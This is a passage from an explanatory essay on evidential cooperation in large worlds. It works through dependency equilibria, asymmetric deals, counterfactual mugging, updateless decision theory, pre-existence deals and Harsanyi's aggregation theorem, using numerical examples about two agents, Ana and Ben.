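If the first player cooperates, the second does so with probability 0.75, and the first expects a payoff of 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. If the first defects, the second cooperates with probability 0.25, and the first expects 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5 again. Neither action is better, so both can have positive probability.

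Certain mutual cooperation is an equilibrium too, but showing this takes an extra step, because we can't calculate what follows from defection if its probability is zero. Spohn therefore considers a series of beliefs in which the probability of defection is positive but shrinks towards zero. If the players only ever defect together, each expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Every Nash equilibrium is also an equilibrium in Spohn's sense, including certain mutual defection.

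Spohn says that dependency equilibria seem to be "causal nonsense", since each player's action appears to depend on the other's. He answers that two events can be correlated without either causing the other if they have a common cause. Something might produce both players' decision situations and so connect their choices. *Dependency Equilibria*, a later manuscript by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, keeps the assumption that the choices are causally independent and drops only the assumption of probabilistic independence. Treutlein suggests that for civilisations that never had a common cause in the ordinary sense, similar decision procedures in similar situations could produce a logical dependence instead.

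Treutlein also extended the concept to players who are unsure of each other's values and circumstances. The corresponding version of Nash's concept is the *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, in which each player does as well as they can given their beliefs about the others, while treating the others' actions as independent of their own. With additively separable utilities, everyone in such an equilibrium pursues their own goals at home. Treutlein proves that a plan is a dependency equilibrium if it assigns each player a definite action and is a Pareto improvement on a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The proof constructs beliefs on which anyone who departs from the plan should expect the others to return to the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, so nobody expects to gain by departing.

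Many compromises can be dependency equilibria. At q = 0.5, every equal exchange between Ana and Ben of up to 0.64 is one, and so is keeping everything. Ana and Ben therefore need something beyond this concept to predict which compromise reasoners would converge on. Treutlein also acknowledges that the model assumes all players share the same beliefs about how others act. He considers this too restrictive unless something like repeated interaction or mutual simulation produces those shared beliefs.

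Some plans that look cooperative are not improvements. In one of Treutlein's examples, each player is equally likely to be of either of two types. A player can produce 2 units of utility for each type, or 3 for its own type and none for the other. With two players, each gets 4 units if both cooperate and 4.5 on average if both are selfish, because half of the time the other player has the same goals. With ten players, each gets 20 if all cooperate and 16.5 on average if all are selfish, because what the nine others do now matters more to each player than what it does itself.

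### When the parties face different choices

Ana and Ben face the same choice, so it is clear what it means for Ben to do the same as Ana. If one agent can send strawberry cake and another has only vanilla, it's much less clear what the first should expect after sending a slice.

*Asymmetric ECL* (Finnveden, 2023) suggests looking for similarity in how agents decide. Ana could follow a procedure that searches for a joint plan that is Pareto optimal, fair, easy to settle on, and expected by every participant to benefit them. Even agents in very different situations might follow this procedure for the same reasons. In one of the paper's examples, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, while Bob can only transfer money to her dollar for dollar. Each thinks that following the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. If Bob's part of the plan is to send $2.33, Alice expects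 to gain 0.5 × $2.33 − $1 and Bob expects to gain 0.5 × $5 − $2.33, or about $0.17 each.

If one of the two can scale their contribution up or down, a mutually beneficial deal exists whenever

D(Alice, Bob) × D(Bob, Alice) × (gain to Alice ÷ cost to Bob) × (gain to Bob ÷ cost to Alice) > 1.

Here D(Alice, Bob) is how much Alice's participation raises the probability, in her view, that Bob participates, and D(Bob, Alice) is the reverse. Suppose Alice wants paperclips and Bob wants staples. Alice can make six staples with the resources for one paperclip, while Bob needs the same resources for either item. If both values of D are 0.1, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 × 6 = 0.06, so there is no deal.

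The result changes if the universe contains huge numbers of agents like Alice and like Bob. Alice's own paperclips then hardly matter. Her participation reduces the number of paperclips mainly by making other agents with her goals more likely to participate too, and so to make fewer. Suppose that her participation raises their probability of participating by 20 percentage points, and that Bob's does the same for agents like him. Finnveden then divides the product by 0.2 × 0.2, which gives 1.5, so a deal is possible. The numbers of agents on the two sides cancel out, because a deal can be lopsided enough to make up for a difference between them.

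Three-way deals raise a further problem. In another of Finnveden's examples, two agents can gain by cooperating at the expense of a third, and compensating the third would leave them worse off than excluding it. The third would prefer that nobody cooperated, so the procedure can't assume that every agent's alternative to the deal is no cooperation at all.

### Agents who share your values

Finnveden divides by the correlations within each group, which also limits the argument that many weak correlations add up. They do add up, but so do the correlations with agents who share one's goals, and those increase the loss to one's own goals from giving. Oesterheld assumes that all the goals are unrelated, so the calculation omits this extra loss.

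Suppose there are equally many Anas and Bens, and that Ana's choice is four times as strong evidence about another Ana as about a Ben. The ratio of the weaker evidence to the stronger, one quarter, then replaces q in the earlier formula. The best exchange is 0.059, compared with 0.5 if her choice were equally strong evidence about both. Only the ratio matters, so D values of 0.8 and 0.2 give the same result as 0.04 and 0.01. For the makers of paperclips and staples, the same four-to-one ratio reduces the product to 6/16, or 0.375, and the deal fails.

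Views differ on how large this ratio is. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Nguyen and Aldred, 2024) presents ECL as potentially a crucial consideration for anyone trying to do good. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) proposes a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with others. He doubts that ECL should guide the decisions of humans or early AIs, and probably also those of advanced superintelligences. Jim makes a sceptical case in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, written in 2023 and posted later, and credits DiGiovanni with a better version of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the subject says that ECL is not currently one of the organisation's research priorities, although some of the work took place there.

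This seems to me the most serious objection to large gifts, because a larger universe doesn't answer it. Finnveden also expects agents to have more evidential influence over those who are more similar to them, and gives this as a reason some deals will fail. But a small exchange can still be worth making at a low ratio if returns diminish steeply, or if one side can help the other while giving up very little.

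### Who reasons like this?

Oesterheld doubts that human reasoning correlates almost only with that of near-copies, who would mostly share our values anyway, because agents with very different minds and goals can use the same decision theory. An evidential decision theorist can want paperclips or the relief of suffering. However, he also says that acting for a particular reason gives you no evidence about agents who don't know or care about that reason. If Ana gives because of an argument about correlated decisions, her gift is evidence about other agents who take such arguments seriously. Such agents may be rare, but that matters little if the universe is large enough and they are as common among the Bens as among the Anas.

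Correlations could also be negative, meaning that some agents are less likely to give if Ana gives. Oesterheld thinks this is unlikely to matter much. Learning that one agent cooperates would presumably raise your estimate of how many others do. There is also a mathematical limit to negative correlation. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always act alike.

Others can't aim to help a cause they don't think of, which is a separate problem for an agent with unusual values. Oesterheld accepts that agents who are very uncertain about what a value system contains will do little for it, even if they give it a high weight. Rarity alone doesn't rule out gains from compromise, since the rare type in Treutlein's earlier example gained more than half, but that example assumes everyone knows the rare type's goals. General policies, such as avoiding large harms to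 other value systems, could also benefit a cause that nobody has thought of, though probably less than help aimed at it would.

The hardest question is how Ana should estimate D. What she should believe about Ben, given that she gives, depends on how he decides, which in turn depends on what he believes about her, given that he gives. This circularity need not be contradictory, because a dependency equilibrium is a set of beliefs and choices that are consistent with each other. But "both give" and "both keep" are each consistent in this way. Oesterheld suspects that there is no simple general account of how different agents' decisions correlate, and Finnveden wonders whether his procedure still works when everyone is making wild guesses about everyone else's beliefs. Two careful people could therefore use quite different values of D in the test, and we currently have no good way to tell which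 of them is right.

### The evidentialist's wager

Ana may also be unsure which decision theory is correct. In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an altruist in her position should usually act on evidential decision theory, even if she thinks causal decision theory is considerably more likely to be right.

In a variant of Newcomb's problem, you can take either box B alone or both boxes A and B. Box A contains one dose of a life-saving drug. Box B contains ten doses if a reliable predictor expected you to take only B, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only B, since you should then expect ten doses. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the contents are already fixed and taking both gets you one more dose. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, which used the standard version with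 money, about 30% favoured taking both boxes and about 20% favoured taking one.

If many similar agents elsewhere face the same choice, taking only B is evidence that they save more lives too. This raises the stakes according to evidential decision theory but not according to causal decision theory. MacAskill and colleagues argue that you should hedge when the stakes are much higher on one theory than on another and your credences in them aren't very different. To motivate hedging, they consider a case in which box A is certainly empty. The options are then equally good according to causal decision theory, but taking only B is much better according to evidential decision theory. It seems clear that you should take only B, even if you are 90% confident in causal decision theory.

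Suppose Ana has 30% credence in evidential decision theory and weights each theory's verdict by her credence in it, which multiplies D by 0.3. Her best gift is then about 2% of her resources with a single Ben at q = 0.5 who always matches her choice, and about 69% with a hundred possible Bens like him. The calculation assumes we can compare amounts of value between the two theories, which is controversial, and it becomes suspect when a tiny credence is multiplied by enormous stakes.

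The wager also can't justify a large gift if Ana's choice is much stronger evidence about other Anas than about Bens, because even evidential decision theory then recommends only a small gift.

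## Whether a deal binds once the facts are known

Ana may find a deal worth making and rightly expect Ben to keep it, but then learn before doing her part that she will get nothing in return. Whether she should still do it depends partly on whether she ever had a chance to commit herself.

Suppose a fair coin gives one unit of resources to either Ana or Ben and nothing to the other. If the winner keeps everything, Ana's cause gets a utility of either 1 or 0, so its expected utility before the toss is 0.5. If the winner always divides the unit evenly between the two causes, Ana's cause gets a utility of √0.5, or about 0.71, however the coin lands. But once Ana has won, dividing the unit lowers her cause's utility from 1 to 0.71, and Ben has nothing to give her in return.

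These figures fit three quite different histories:

- Ana and Ben knew about the toss beforehand and signed a contract to share.
- Both existed before the toss but heard of it only afterwards. They would have signed if they had had time.
- The coin decided which of them would ever exist, so the winner was never around to sign anything.

### Commitments made in time

With a contract, the deal is ordinary insurance. Even a causal decision theorist signs, because the contract takes effect only if both parties sign, and a court then makes the winner pay.

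It is less clear whether Ana is bound if she only promised herself that she would share. DiGiovanni argues that forming an intention does not bind anyone. He relies on Hedden's (2015) idea of *time-slice rationality*, which treats a person at two different times as two decision-makers because they have different evidence, even if they share the same values. On this view, the earlier Ana can bind the later one by arranging a penalty. If she only forms an intention, the later Ana has no more duty to carry it out than other people have to follow a norm because Ana endorses it. DiGiovanni grants that we often get our later selves to go to the gym or keep a friend's secret, but he thinks this works because the later self has her own reasons to comply, such as avoiding a bad conscience.

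A case of Derek Parfit's seems to count against this view. A driver finds a hitchhiker stranded in the desert and will rescue him only if she can tell that he will pay her once they reach the city. Carlsmith, whom DiGiovanni quotes, points out that the hitchhiker would gladly rig up a bomb that blows off his arm if he fails to pay. So why not skip the bomb and just pay? DiGiovanni answers that once the hitchhiker is in the city, only the bomb gives him a reason to pay. He compares the hitchhiker at that point to the hitchhiker's mother, who values her son's survival as much as her son does. If she met the two of them in the city and the harmless driver demanded that she burn $5, she would have no reason to do it.

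People who reason like this do worse on average than people who pay. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that it does not count against a decision rule if the rule leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, shows that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it. For example, the defence would seem to excuse people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since they too could have done better by binding themselves before the prediction.

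### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) gives the standard example of a missed chance to commit. Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails. It asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If you had been warned, you could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if you refused. But you first hear about the game after the toss, when paying can only cost you $100. Nesov also rules out some easy reasons for paying. Omega will never come back, and if there are many worlds, the coin landed on tails in practically all of them, so paying wouldn't help a luckier version of you elsewhere.

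Both causal and evidential decision theorists refuse to pay. The LessWrong entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes this as an inconsistency over time, because they would have seen the value of agreeing if someone had asked them before the toss. Evidential decision theory helped with Ben, but it does not help here because you already know that the coin landed on tails, so paying is no evidence that you will get $10,000.

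An updateless agent pays even though it knows how the coin landed. It compares policies that specify an act for every observation it might make, calculating each policy's expected utility with the probabilities it had at the start. It then takes the act that the best policy specifies for what it has observed.

In most decisions, choosing the best policy in advance gives the same advice as updating on the evidence. The best umbrella policy combines the best act for rain with the best act for sunshine, because what you would do in the rain makes no difference to your sunny days. In counterfactual mugging, what you get after heads depends on what you would do after tails, so the two approaches can give different advice.

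A comment on Nesov's post gives an everyday version. A company is selling its last two $100 tickets, one of which must win $10,000. You are out, so a neighbour buys one for you, and it loses. Other commenters thought you should pay him back, which suggests that we sometimes do honour deals we would have made. But this case differs from Omega's because, as one of them objected, you also have a long-standing relationship with your neighbour and may want him to do you similar favours in future.

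The next case seems to favour updatelessness more clearly, but an evidential decision theorist who updates can pay here too. Suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid after the other result. People who always pay end up $9,900 ahead after either result, while people who always refuse get nothing. If the evidential decision theorist expects to act alike after heads and after tails, paying now is evidence that she would have paid after the other result. The case separates the two views only if something removes this evidence, for example if Omega asks for $200 after tails.

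Another argument for updatelessness is that it is stable. An agent that expects to refuse Omega, but would prefer not to, has an incentive to modify itself beforehand. The LessWrong entry raises this as a safety concern because self-modification by an AI system is risky. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski investigates which properties of AI systems would persist under self-modification, and sketches results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

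However, stability only gives an agent a reason to make commitments about facts it hasn't learned yet. If you decide today to become updateless, you can expect to profit from tosses whose results you don't know, but not from applying the policy to a toss you already know you lost. This matters a great deal for pre-existence deals, because nobody can decide anything before knowing that they exist.

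An updateless agent also has to consider how likely it was to meet other predictors, even after it has met Omega. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines a predictor who gives $10,000 to everyone who would have refused to pay Omega. With these payoffs, paying Omega is the better policy only if this second predictor was less than about half as likely to appear as Omega.

Another question is how long an agent should keep honoring such a deal. Suppose Omega returns every week with the same request about the same coin toss, and would have paid out every week if the coin had landed on heads. An updateless agent pays every time because of what it would have received on heads, even years after learning that the coin landed on tails.

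A defender can reply that you are choosing a policy rather than a single act, and that the policy of paying makes the most money. DiGiovanni answers that it makes the most money only according to the prior. You no longer have the uncertainty that the prior describes, so judging your choice by it assumes that updatelessness is correct.

### Deals from before anyone existed

Now return to the usual case, in which Ana and Ben each have one unit of resources if they exist. Each exists independently with prior probability q, and each wants their cause to do well whether or not they are around to see it. Suppose that everyone who exists gives a share x to the other's cause. Before anyone exists, the expected utility for Ana's cause is then

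q√(1 − x) + q√x.

Ana's own spending and Ben's gift are both multiplied by q, so the best value of x is one half whatever q is. Under a pre-existence deal, an improbable counterpart still delivers less often, but nobody offers it less, so the double decrease disappears.

| Probability q | Ex ante, no deal | Ex ante, even split | Ana exists, no deal | Ana exists, even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
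| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

The even split always raises the prior expectation by 41%. Once Ana knows she exists, the split gives her an expected utility of √0.5 × (1 + q), which is more than the 1 she would get without the deal only if q is above about 0.41. At q = 0.1, she expects to lose more than a fifth of her utility by keeping the deal.

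She could give less. When q = 0.1, an Ana who knows she exists does best by giving about 1% of her resources. If everyone followed that policy, the prior expectation for her cause would be only 0.109, so they would miss more than three quarters of the gain from an even split.

If only one of the two can exist, as when a coin flip determines which one, Ana never benefits from the even split once she exists, because she can be certain that Ben doesn't exist to help her cause.

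### Insurance that always arrives too late

Armstrong argues in the third part of his 2017 series, *Acausal Trade*, that an agent who exists has no reason to honour such a deal. He compares the deal to insurance against never existing.

Armstrong begins with why an agent might change its decision theory. A causal decision theorist who expects to meet a predictor can profit by becoming someone who takes only one box, and anyone who thinks about counterfactual mugging early enough can profit by becoming someone who pays. He believes that any reasonable agent will make this change early. But if you first hear of the game when Omega tells you that the coin came up tails, he thinks you should keep your money, because you got lucky and would gain nothing by undoing your luck.

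To show how odd the alternative is, he replaces the coin with the statement that 17 × 19 = 323. You may be unsure for a moment whether this is true. It would be strange to commit during that moment to paying if the statement is true, when you could just do the multiplication.

An agent that might not have existed already exists by the time it can make a deal. Suppose Omega tells you that there was a 50% chance you would have been born with radically different values, which you find stupid. You might have gained from a deal with that other person before either of you existed, but there was nobody to make it. Once you exist, you can only lose by serving those values. Armstrong concludes that insurance against never existing always comes too late. He adds that even if some ideal decision theory required agents to honour these deals, an agent that didn't honour them would have no incentive to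 start, so neither humans nor the agents we create have to.

That last step is a little hasty. Suppose a charity that values both causes is about to toss a coin to decide whether to build an Ana or a Ben. It can design either one to share, which raises each cause's expected utility from 0.5 to 0.71. The deal comes too late for the agent it builds, but the charity made an ordinary commitment before the coin toss.

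Armstrong allows several exceptions, including doubt about whether you are real. Suppose again that only one of the two exists, and that Ben, if he is the one, simulates Ana and shares only if the simulated Ana does. If Ana cares about her cause in the world outside the simulation, she gains 0.71 by sharing if she is simulated and loses 0.29 if she is real. She should share if she thinks the chance that she is simulated is more than about 29%. By the same reasoning, a 1% chance is enough to justify paying Omega. But the exception doesn't apply if the predictor works out what you would do without simulating you. It also conflicts with the assumption that Omega is honest, because Omega would be lying if it told a simulated person that the coin had already landed on tails.

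Enforcement is another exception. Ana should share if a large network of agents will punish her for refusing and the punishment would reduce her utility by more than 0.29. But then she has an ordinary incentive to comply.

The remaining exception applies if all possible worlds are equally real and Ana cares about what happens in them. Real Bens then exist whose gifts help her cause, so Armstrong regards this as ordinary acausal trade. An even split is still worthwhile only if her choice is at least 0.41 times as strong evidence about Bens as it is about other Anas.

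### Reasoning as someone who may not exist

Armstrong's argument assumes that Ana can take her own existence for granted. But suppose Ben exists instead and works out what she would have done. Nobody in his world has Ana's experiences, yet her reasoning still affects how much her cause receives. If she would have reasoned "I exist, so the deal is off", Ben discovers this and gives nothing. The real Ana and the merely possible one follow the same reasoning, so the real one can't refuse unless the possible one does too.

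This is a good argument that a policy of refusing does worse, judged before the facts are known, and Armstrong accepts it. It doesn't show that the real Ana loses by refusing. Anyone who actually experiences thinking about the deal exists, and the real Ana gets 1 by keeping everything. The argument can change her mind only if she doubts which Ana she is, as in the simulation case, or if she already judges her choice by the policy it belongs to.

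A different problem arises when Ana's choice affects whether she exists. Suppose the year's harvest is equally likely to be good or bad, and a good one adds 10 to the utility of her cause. After a good harvest, a reliable predictor creates Ana only if she would burn half of her resources. After a bad one, it creates her only if she would keep them all. Given that she exists, if she burns half, the harvest must have been good, and she can expect a utility of 10.71. If she keeps everything, it must have been bad, and she can expect 1. If Ana follows evidential decision theory and updates on her existence, she therefore burns half of her resources, even though this cannot improve the harvest.

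But the harvest is equally likely to be good whatever Ana's policy is. Before the harvest, a policy of burning is worth 5.35 to her cause and a policy of keeping is worth 5.5, so an updateless Ana keeps her resources.

So there is something wrong with always updating on your own existence, but this doesn't show that Ana should share with Ben. A causal decision theorist can update on her existence and still keep her resources in the harvest case, because she knows that burning them cannot change the weather. The example is a problem for people who combine evidential reasoning with updating on their existence, which is how Ana assessed most of the earlier deals. And in her problem with Ben, she exists with probability q whatever she decides, so updating doesn't give her this illusion of control.

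An agent who updates on her existence is different from one who doesn't care about worlds without her. Ana makes the same choice either way when it has no effect on whether she exists, but in the harvest case, ignoring worlds without her leads her to burn resources. If she ignores them, she also has to decide how good a world without her is compared with one that contains her. Normally we can add a constant to all of an agent's utilities without changing her choices. But if she counts every world without her as zero, adding a constant to the rest can change whether she wants to exist.

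### Are such trades so unusual?

There may also be nothing strange about giving resources to agents who turn out not to exist. Ana did this whenever she gave to Ben without knowing whether he existed and he turned out not to. Agents who refuse every deal that may turn out this way have fewer counterparts to choose from and may miss the best terms. Omega's offer is an extreme example, since Omega would pay a hundred times what it asks for. Agents who dislike risk may also offer unusually good terms, because they will give up a lot for a better chance of reaching some minimum. Dealing with agents who may not exist wastes resources more often, so the terms have to be good enough to make up for it.

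This is right about deals that Ana makes while she is still unsure whether Ben exists, but it doesn't follow that she should pay after learning that he doesn't. The fact that insurance is normal doesn't give her a reason to buy fire cover for last year. The argument extends to deals she could never have accepted in time only for someone who is already updateless. For such a person, the wider choice of deals is an advantage, but only as judged from the prior.

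### How much ignorance to pretend to

Suppose Ana accepts that she should act on the deal she would have made in ignorance. She then has to decide how much of what she knows to set aside when she imagines making that deal.

Wei Dai (2012), in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, imagines an agent that wants only paperclips. Omega tells it that the millionth digit of pi is odd, so Omega has given it control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, an agent that wants staples would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The agent that wants staples now asks for control. It argues that before they knew the digit, each would have agreed to give the other control, since this gave each a 50% chance of 10²⁰ of its favourite item instead of a 50% chance of 10¹⁰.

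Dai asks how far to take this if the staples agent is right. What would the paperclip agent have agreed to if it hadn't known the first digit of pi, or that 1 + 1 = 2?

One commenter suggested that agents should set aside only the knowledge they don't share. In counterfactual mugging, the version of you that sees heads and the version that sees tails disagree about how the coin landed, so they can coordinate only by ignoring the result. Both agents in Dai's problem can calculate the digit, so they don't have to ignore it, and the paperclip agent can keep control.

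Dai replied that before the agent had the computing power to check the digit, rewriting itself into an agent that gives up control would have seemed right. The commenter eventually said he no longer knew the correct answer. If his first suggestion was right, it matters why Ben doesn't exist. In that case, if a coin toss decided whether Ben exists, each possible agent sees a different result, and they should ignore it. But if arithmetic that both could check ruled out Ben's existence, Ana owes him nothing.

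Lukas Gloor considers a milder form of updatelessness in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR is an older name for ECL). In his example, two brothers share a pizza, and one is hungrier and likes pizza more. If they had agreed on a split before knowing which brother that would be, both would have wanted him to get more. Gloor calls the corresponding idea for distant agents *updateless compromise*. Each agent sets the terms from some earlier point of commitment, without using everything it now knows about who is easy to help. That point might be when the agent first understood the relevant decision theory, or a hypothetical state of ignorance about even logical facts.

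Gloor himself doubts that people could stick to the compromise after finding out they are on the losing side. He also thinks there is no true original position to go back to, because even someone who has hardly thought about the subject probably has a rough idea of whether their values would benefit. If you commit because you expect to win, you can't conclude that people who expect to lose will do the same.

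Ana and Ben have the same difficulty if one of them was more likely to exist. Suppose their prior probabilities of existing were 0.3 and 0.1. An even split then raises the prior expectation for Ben's cause from 0.10 to 0.28 but lowers it for Ana's from 0.30 to 0.28, so Ana would want to give less even if she could decide before existing. If she and Ben disagree about these probabilities, they may also disagree about what the ideal deal would have been.

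Gloor does think it might be reasonable to commit to a more limited policy of acting as if you had made an earlier commitment if you conclude, after further thought, that making it would have been rational. This policy would cover counterfactual mugging, where you missed the chance to commit beforehand. Whether it also covers commitments from before you existed depends on whether a commitment can be rational for someone who doesn't exist yet.

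### What the disagreement turns on

Nobody disputes that, at q = 0.1, the even split is worth 0.78 to an Ana who exists, or that it raises the prior expectation for her cause to 0.14. Armstrong says that she doesn't profit from the deal because he measures profit from the moment she exists. DiGiovanni finds the opposite assumption in the case for updatelessness. Which policy wins depends on whose probabilities we use to compare them.

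Ana wants her cause to do well even in worlds without her, so before she knew the facts, the possibility that Ben exists alone counted in her favour. Once she knows this possibility is false, it gives her a reason to keep the deal only if she still cares about what would have happened in it, or if she thinks she should still judge her choices by the prior.

She might care about it a little. In the version where only one of them can exist, suppose she gives the world with Ben a weight w relative to her own. Sharing sets her cause back by 0.29 in her own world and advances it by 0.71 in his, so she should share if w is above 0.41. She should pay Omega if w is above 0.01. Many people may feel that they ought to pay Omega but owe nothing to someone who was never born, and Omega's better terms could explain part of this difference.

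Another explanation is that they pay Omega because they would have agreed to the game if someone had asked them earlier. In that case, it matters that they existed earlier, so they can consistently reject pre-existence deals. DiGiovanni objects that people appeal to updatelessness even where no earlier self could have wanted to commit. This is a fair objection to anyone who justifies updatelessness by the value of commitment, but not to someone who simply ranks policies by the prior. She treats existing as one more observation, like seeing tails, and has no reason to follow Armstrong in making it a special case.

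Even this updateless Ana has to consider what Ben would do, because in a world where he exists and she doesn't, he gives half of his resources to her cause only if he is updateless too. Her calculation no longer includes q, but it still includes D, the amount by which her giving raises the probability that he gives. Judged before either exists, the even split is better than no deal only if D is above 0.41, and the best share for her to give is D²/(1 + D²). If updateless Bens are so rare that D is 0.2, she should give about 4% of her resources.

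## When all parties should maximise the same weighted sum

So far, Ana and Ben have only had to settle one number, the share each gives to the other's cause. Agents who want to cooperate more broadly will face many choices, including some they can't foresee, so they need a rule that covers all of them. Oesterheld argues that to get the full gains from trade, everyone should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of the participants' utility functions.

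A *weighted sum* multiplies each party's utility by a fixed non-negative number and adds up the results. If Ana's weight is 2 and Ben's is 1, an outcome worth 3 to her and 4 to him scores 10. Parties who maximise this sum can't also insist on a fair split in every decision, or always help whoever is worse off, so they need a good reason to maximise it.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is about a single ranking that takes everyone's preferences into account. Call it the compromise ranking. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three conditions, which for Ana and Ben come to this:

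- Ana's and Ben's own rankings of lotteries both satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The compromise ranking satisfies those axioms too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for both of them, the compromise ranking puts it at least as high. If it is also better for one of them, the compromise ranking puts it higher. This is the *ex ante Pareto* condition.

If all three hold, the compromise ranking orders lotteries by the expected value of some weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities, with positive weights.

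*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs very little mathematics. Each party's utility runs from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best, and (a, b) is an outcome worth a to Ana and b to Ben. On the compromise scale, (0, 0) has the value 0 and (1, 1) has the value 1. The outcome (1, 0) then has some value w, and (0, 1) some value v.

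1. Compare two coin tosses. The first gives (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The second gives (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails. Either way, Ana has an even chance of a or 0, and Ben has an even chance of b or 0. Both are indifferent, so the compromise ranking must be indifferent too. It follows that the value of (a, b) equals the value of (a, 0) plus the value of (0, b).
2. Ana is indifferent between (a, 0) and a lottery that gives (1, 0) with probability a and (0, 0) otherwise, because this is what it means for her utility to be a. Ben gets 0 in every case. So the value of (a, 0) is aw, and by the same reasoning the value of (0, b) is bv.
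3. Adding these together, the value of (a, b) is wa + vb, which is a weighted sum.

The argument depends mostly on its first step, and an egalitarian may object to that step. Ana and Ben win or lose together under the first toss, whereas under the second, one of them always gets nothing while the other may do well. Someone who thinks equality is good in itself might prefer the first toss even though neither Ana nor Ben does, and Greaves mentions this as a principled reason to reject the ex ante Pareto condition.

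The proof also assumes that any result for Ana can occur together with any result for Ben. Their actual options don't meet this condition, since they can't spend everything on both causes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi relied on this assumption for decades and made it explicit only in 1992. They consider it harmless, because a ranking can cover outcomes that are only logically possible. Other proofs don't use the assumption, but without it the weights may not be unique.

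It is less obvious why the compromise ranking should satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose Ana and Ben both want an indivisible prize, and giving it to either would be equally good. Many people would rather toss a coin than hand it to Ana. This preference violates the independence axiom, which implies that a coin toss between two equally good options is exactly as good as either.

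Harsanyi's conditions don't determine the weights, beyond requiring them to be positive. A compromise ranking that counts Ana's utility a hundred times as much as Ben's can satisfy all three conditions.

### Whether the sum measures welfare

Harsanyi believed he had justified utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark replied that his result applied only to von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which are derived from rankings of lotteries and might not measure how well off anyone is.

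Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the problem with a person whose utility is the square root of her well-being. If two such people have five units of well-being each, their utilities add up to 4.47, but if one has ten units and the other has none, the sum is only 3.16. The total well-being is the same, but the equal distribution is better according to Harsanyi's theorem if the two people have equal weights. This is *prioritarianism*, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. The theorem therefore connects attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. If a moderate amount of well-being for certain is better for a person than double or nothing, then it is also better to spread well-being evenly between people.

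Harsanyi never accepted the distinction, and complained that Sen's way of talking would only disguise the fact that we are utilitarians. Greaves thinks he failed to understand Sen but was right anyway. Before decision theory, people could say which of two lives was better, but it wasn't settled what would make one improvement twice as large as another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare this to saying one box is twice the size of another, which could mean twice the volume, side length or face area. On Greaves's view, Harsanyi picked one reasonable way to make well-being precise, so Sen and Weymark's objection is about the meaning of a word. She holds the historical part of this view only tentatively. Other ways of constructing a scale, such as counting the smallest differences in pleasure a person can notice, may give different results from the one based on lotteries.

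Greaves does accept a separate criticism, that the theorem supports only a weighted total even if each person's utility scale matches their well-being. To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. The principle makes sense only if we can compare levels of well-being between people.

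Ana and Ben can ignore most of this dispute because they want a rule that serves both their causes well, and the rule can do this whether or not the sum measures anybody's welfare. The dispute matters again if someone claims that Ana and Ben's compromise is also the morally best outcome.

### One set of weights for every place

Ana and Ben act in separate places, so each could satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions while maximising a different weighted sum. Treutlein proves that they would then miss possible gains if their utilities are additively separable and the range of results each can produce has a smooth boundary.

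Suppose Ana and Ben both certainly exist, and each counts their own cause twice as much as the other's. Ana gives the amount x that maximises 2√(1 − x) + √x, which is 0.2, and keeps 0.8. Ben does the same, so each ends up with √0.8 + √0.2, or 1.342. With equal weights, each would give half and end up with 1.414. More generally, someone who counts their own cause k times as much as the other's gives 1/(1 + k²).

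| Weight on own cause relative to the other's | Share given | Utility for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.414 |
| 1.1 | 0.452 | 1.413 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.342 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 1.177 |
| Own cause only | 0 | 1 |

At a weight of 2, Ana and Ben would both gain if each gave another 0.01. Each would lose 0.0056 at home and gain 0.0110 in the other place. In Ana's place, she can raise the utility of Ben's cause by about two units for every unit her own cause loses, and Ben can do the reverse in his. Whenever these rates of exchange differ between places, both parties can gain by giving more where they help the most. Maximising a weighted sum sets the rate equal to the ratio of the weights, so different weights leave different rates. The loss is tiny if the weights are close, about 0.1% at a weight of 1.1, so the parties don't need to match each other's weights exactly.

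Conversely, if all parties maximise a weighted sum with the same positive weights, the outcome is always Pareto optimal. Under additive separability, when each party maximises this sum in their own place, they together maximise the total. Any change that helped one party without harming the other would increase the total, so no such change is possible.

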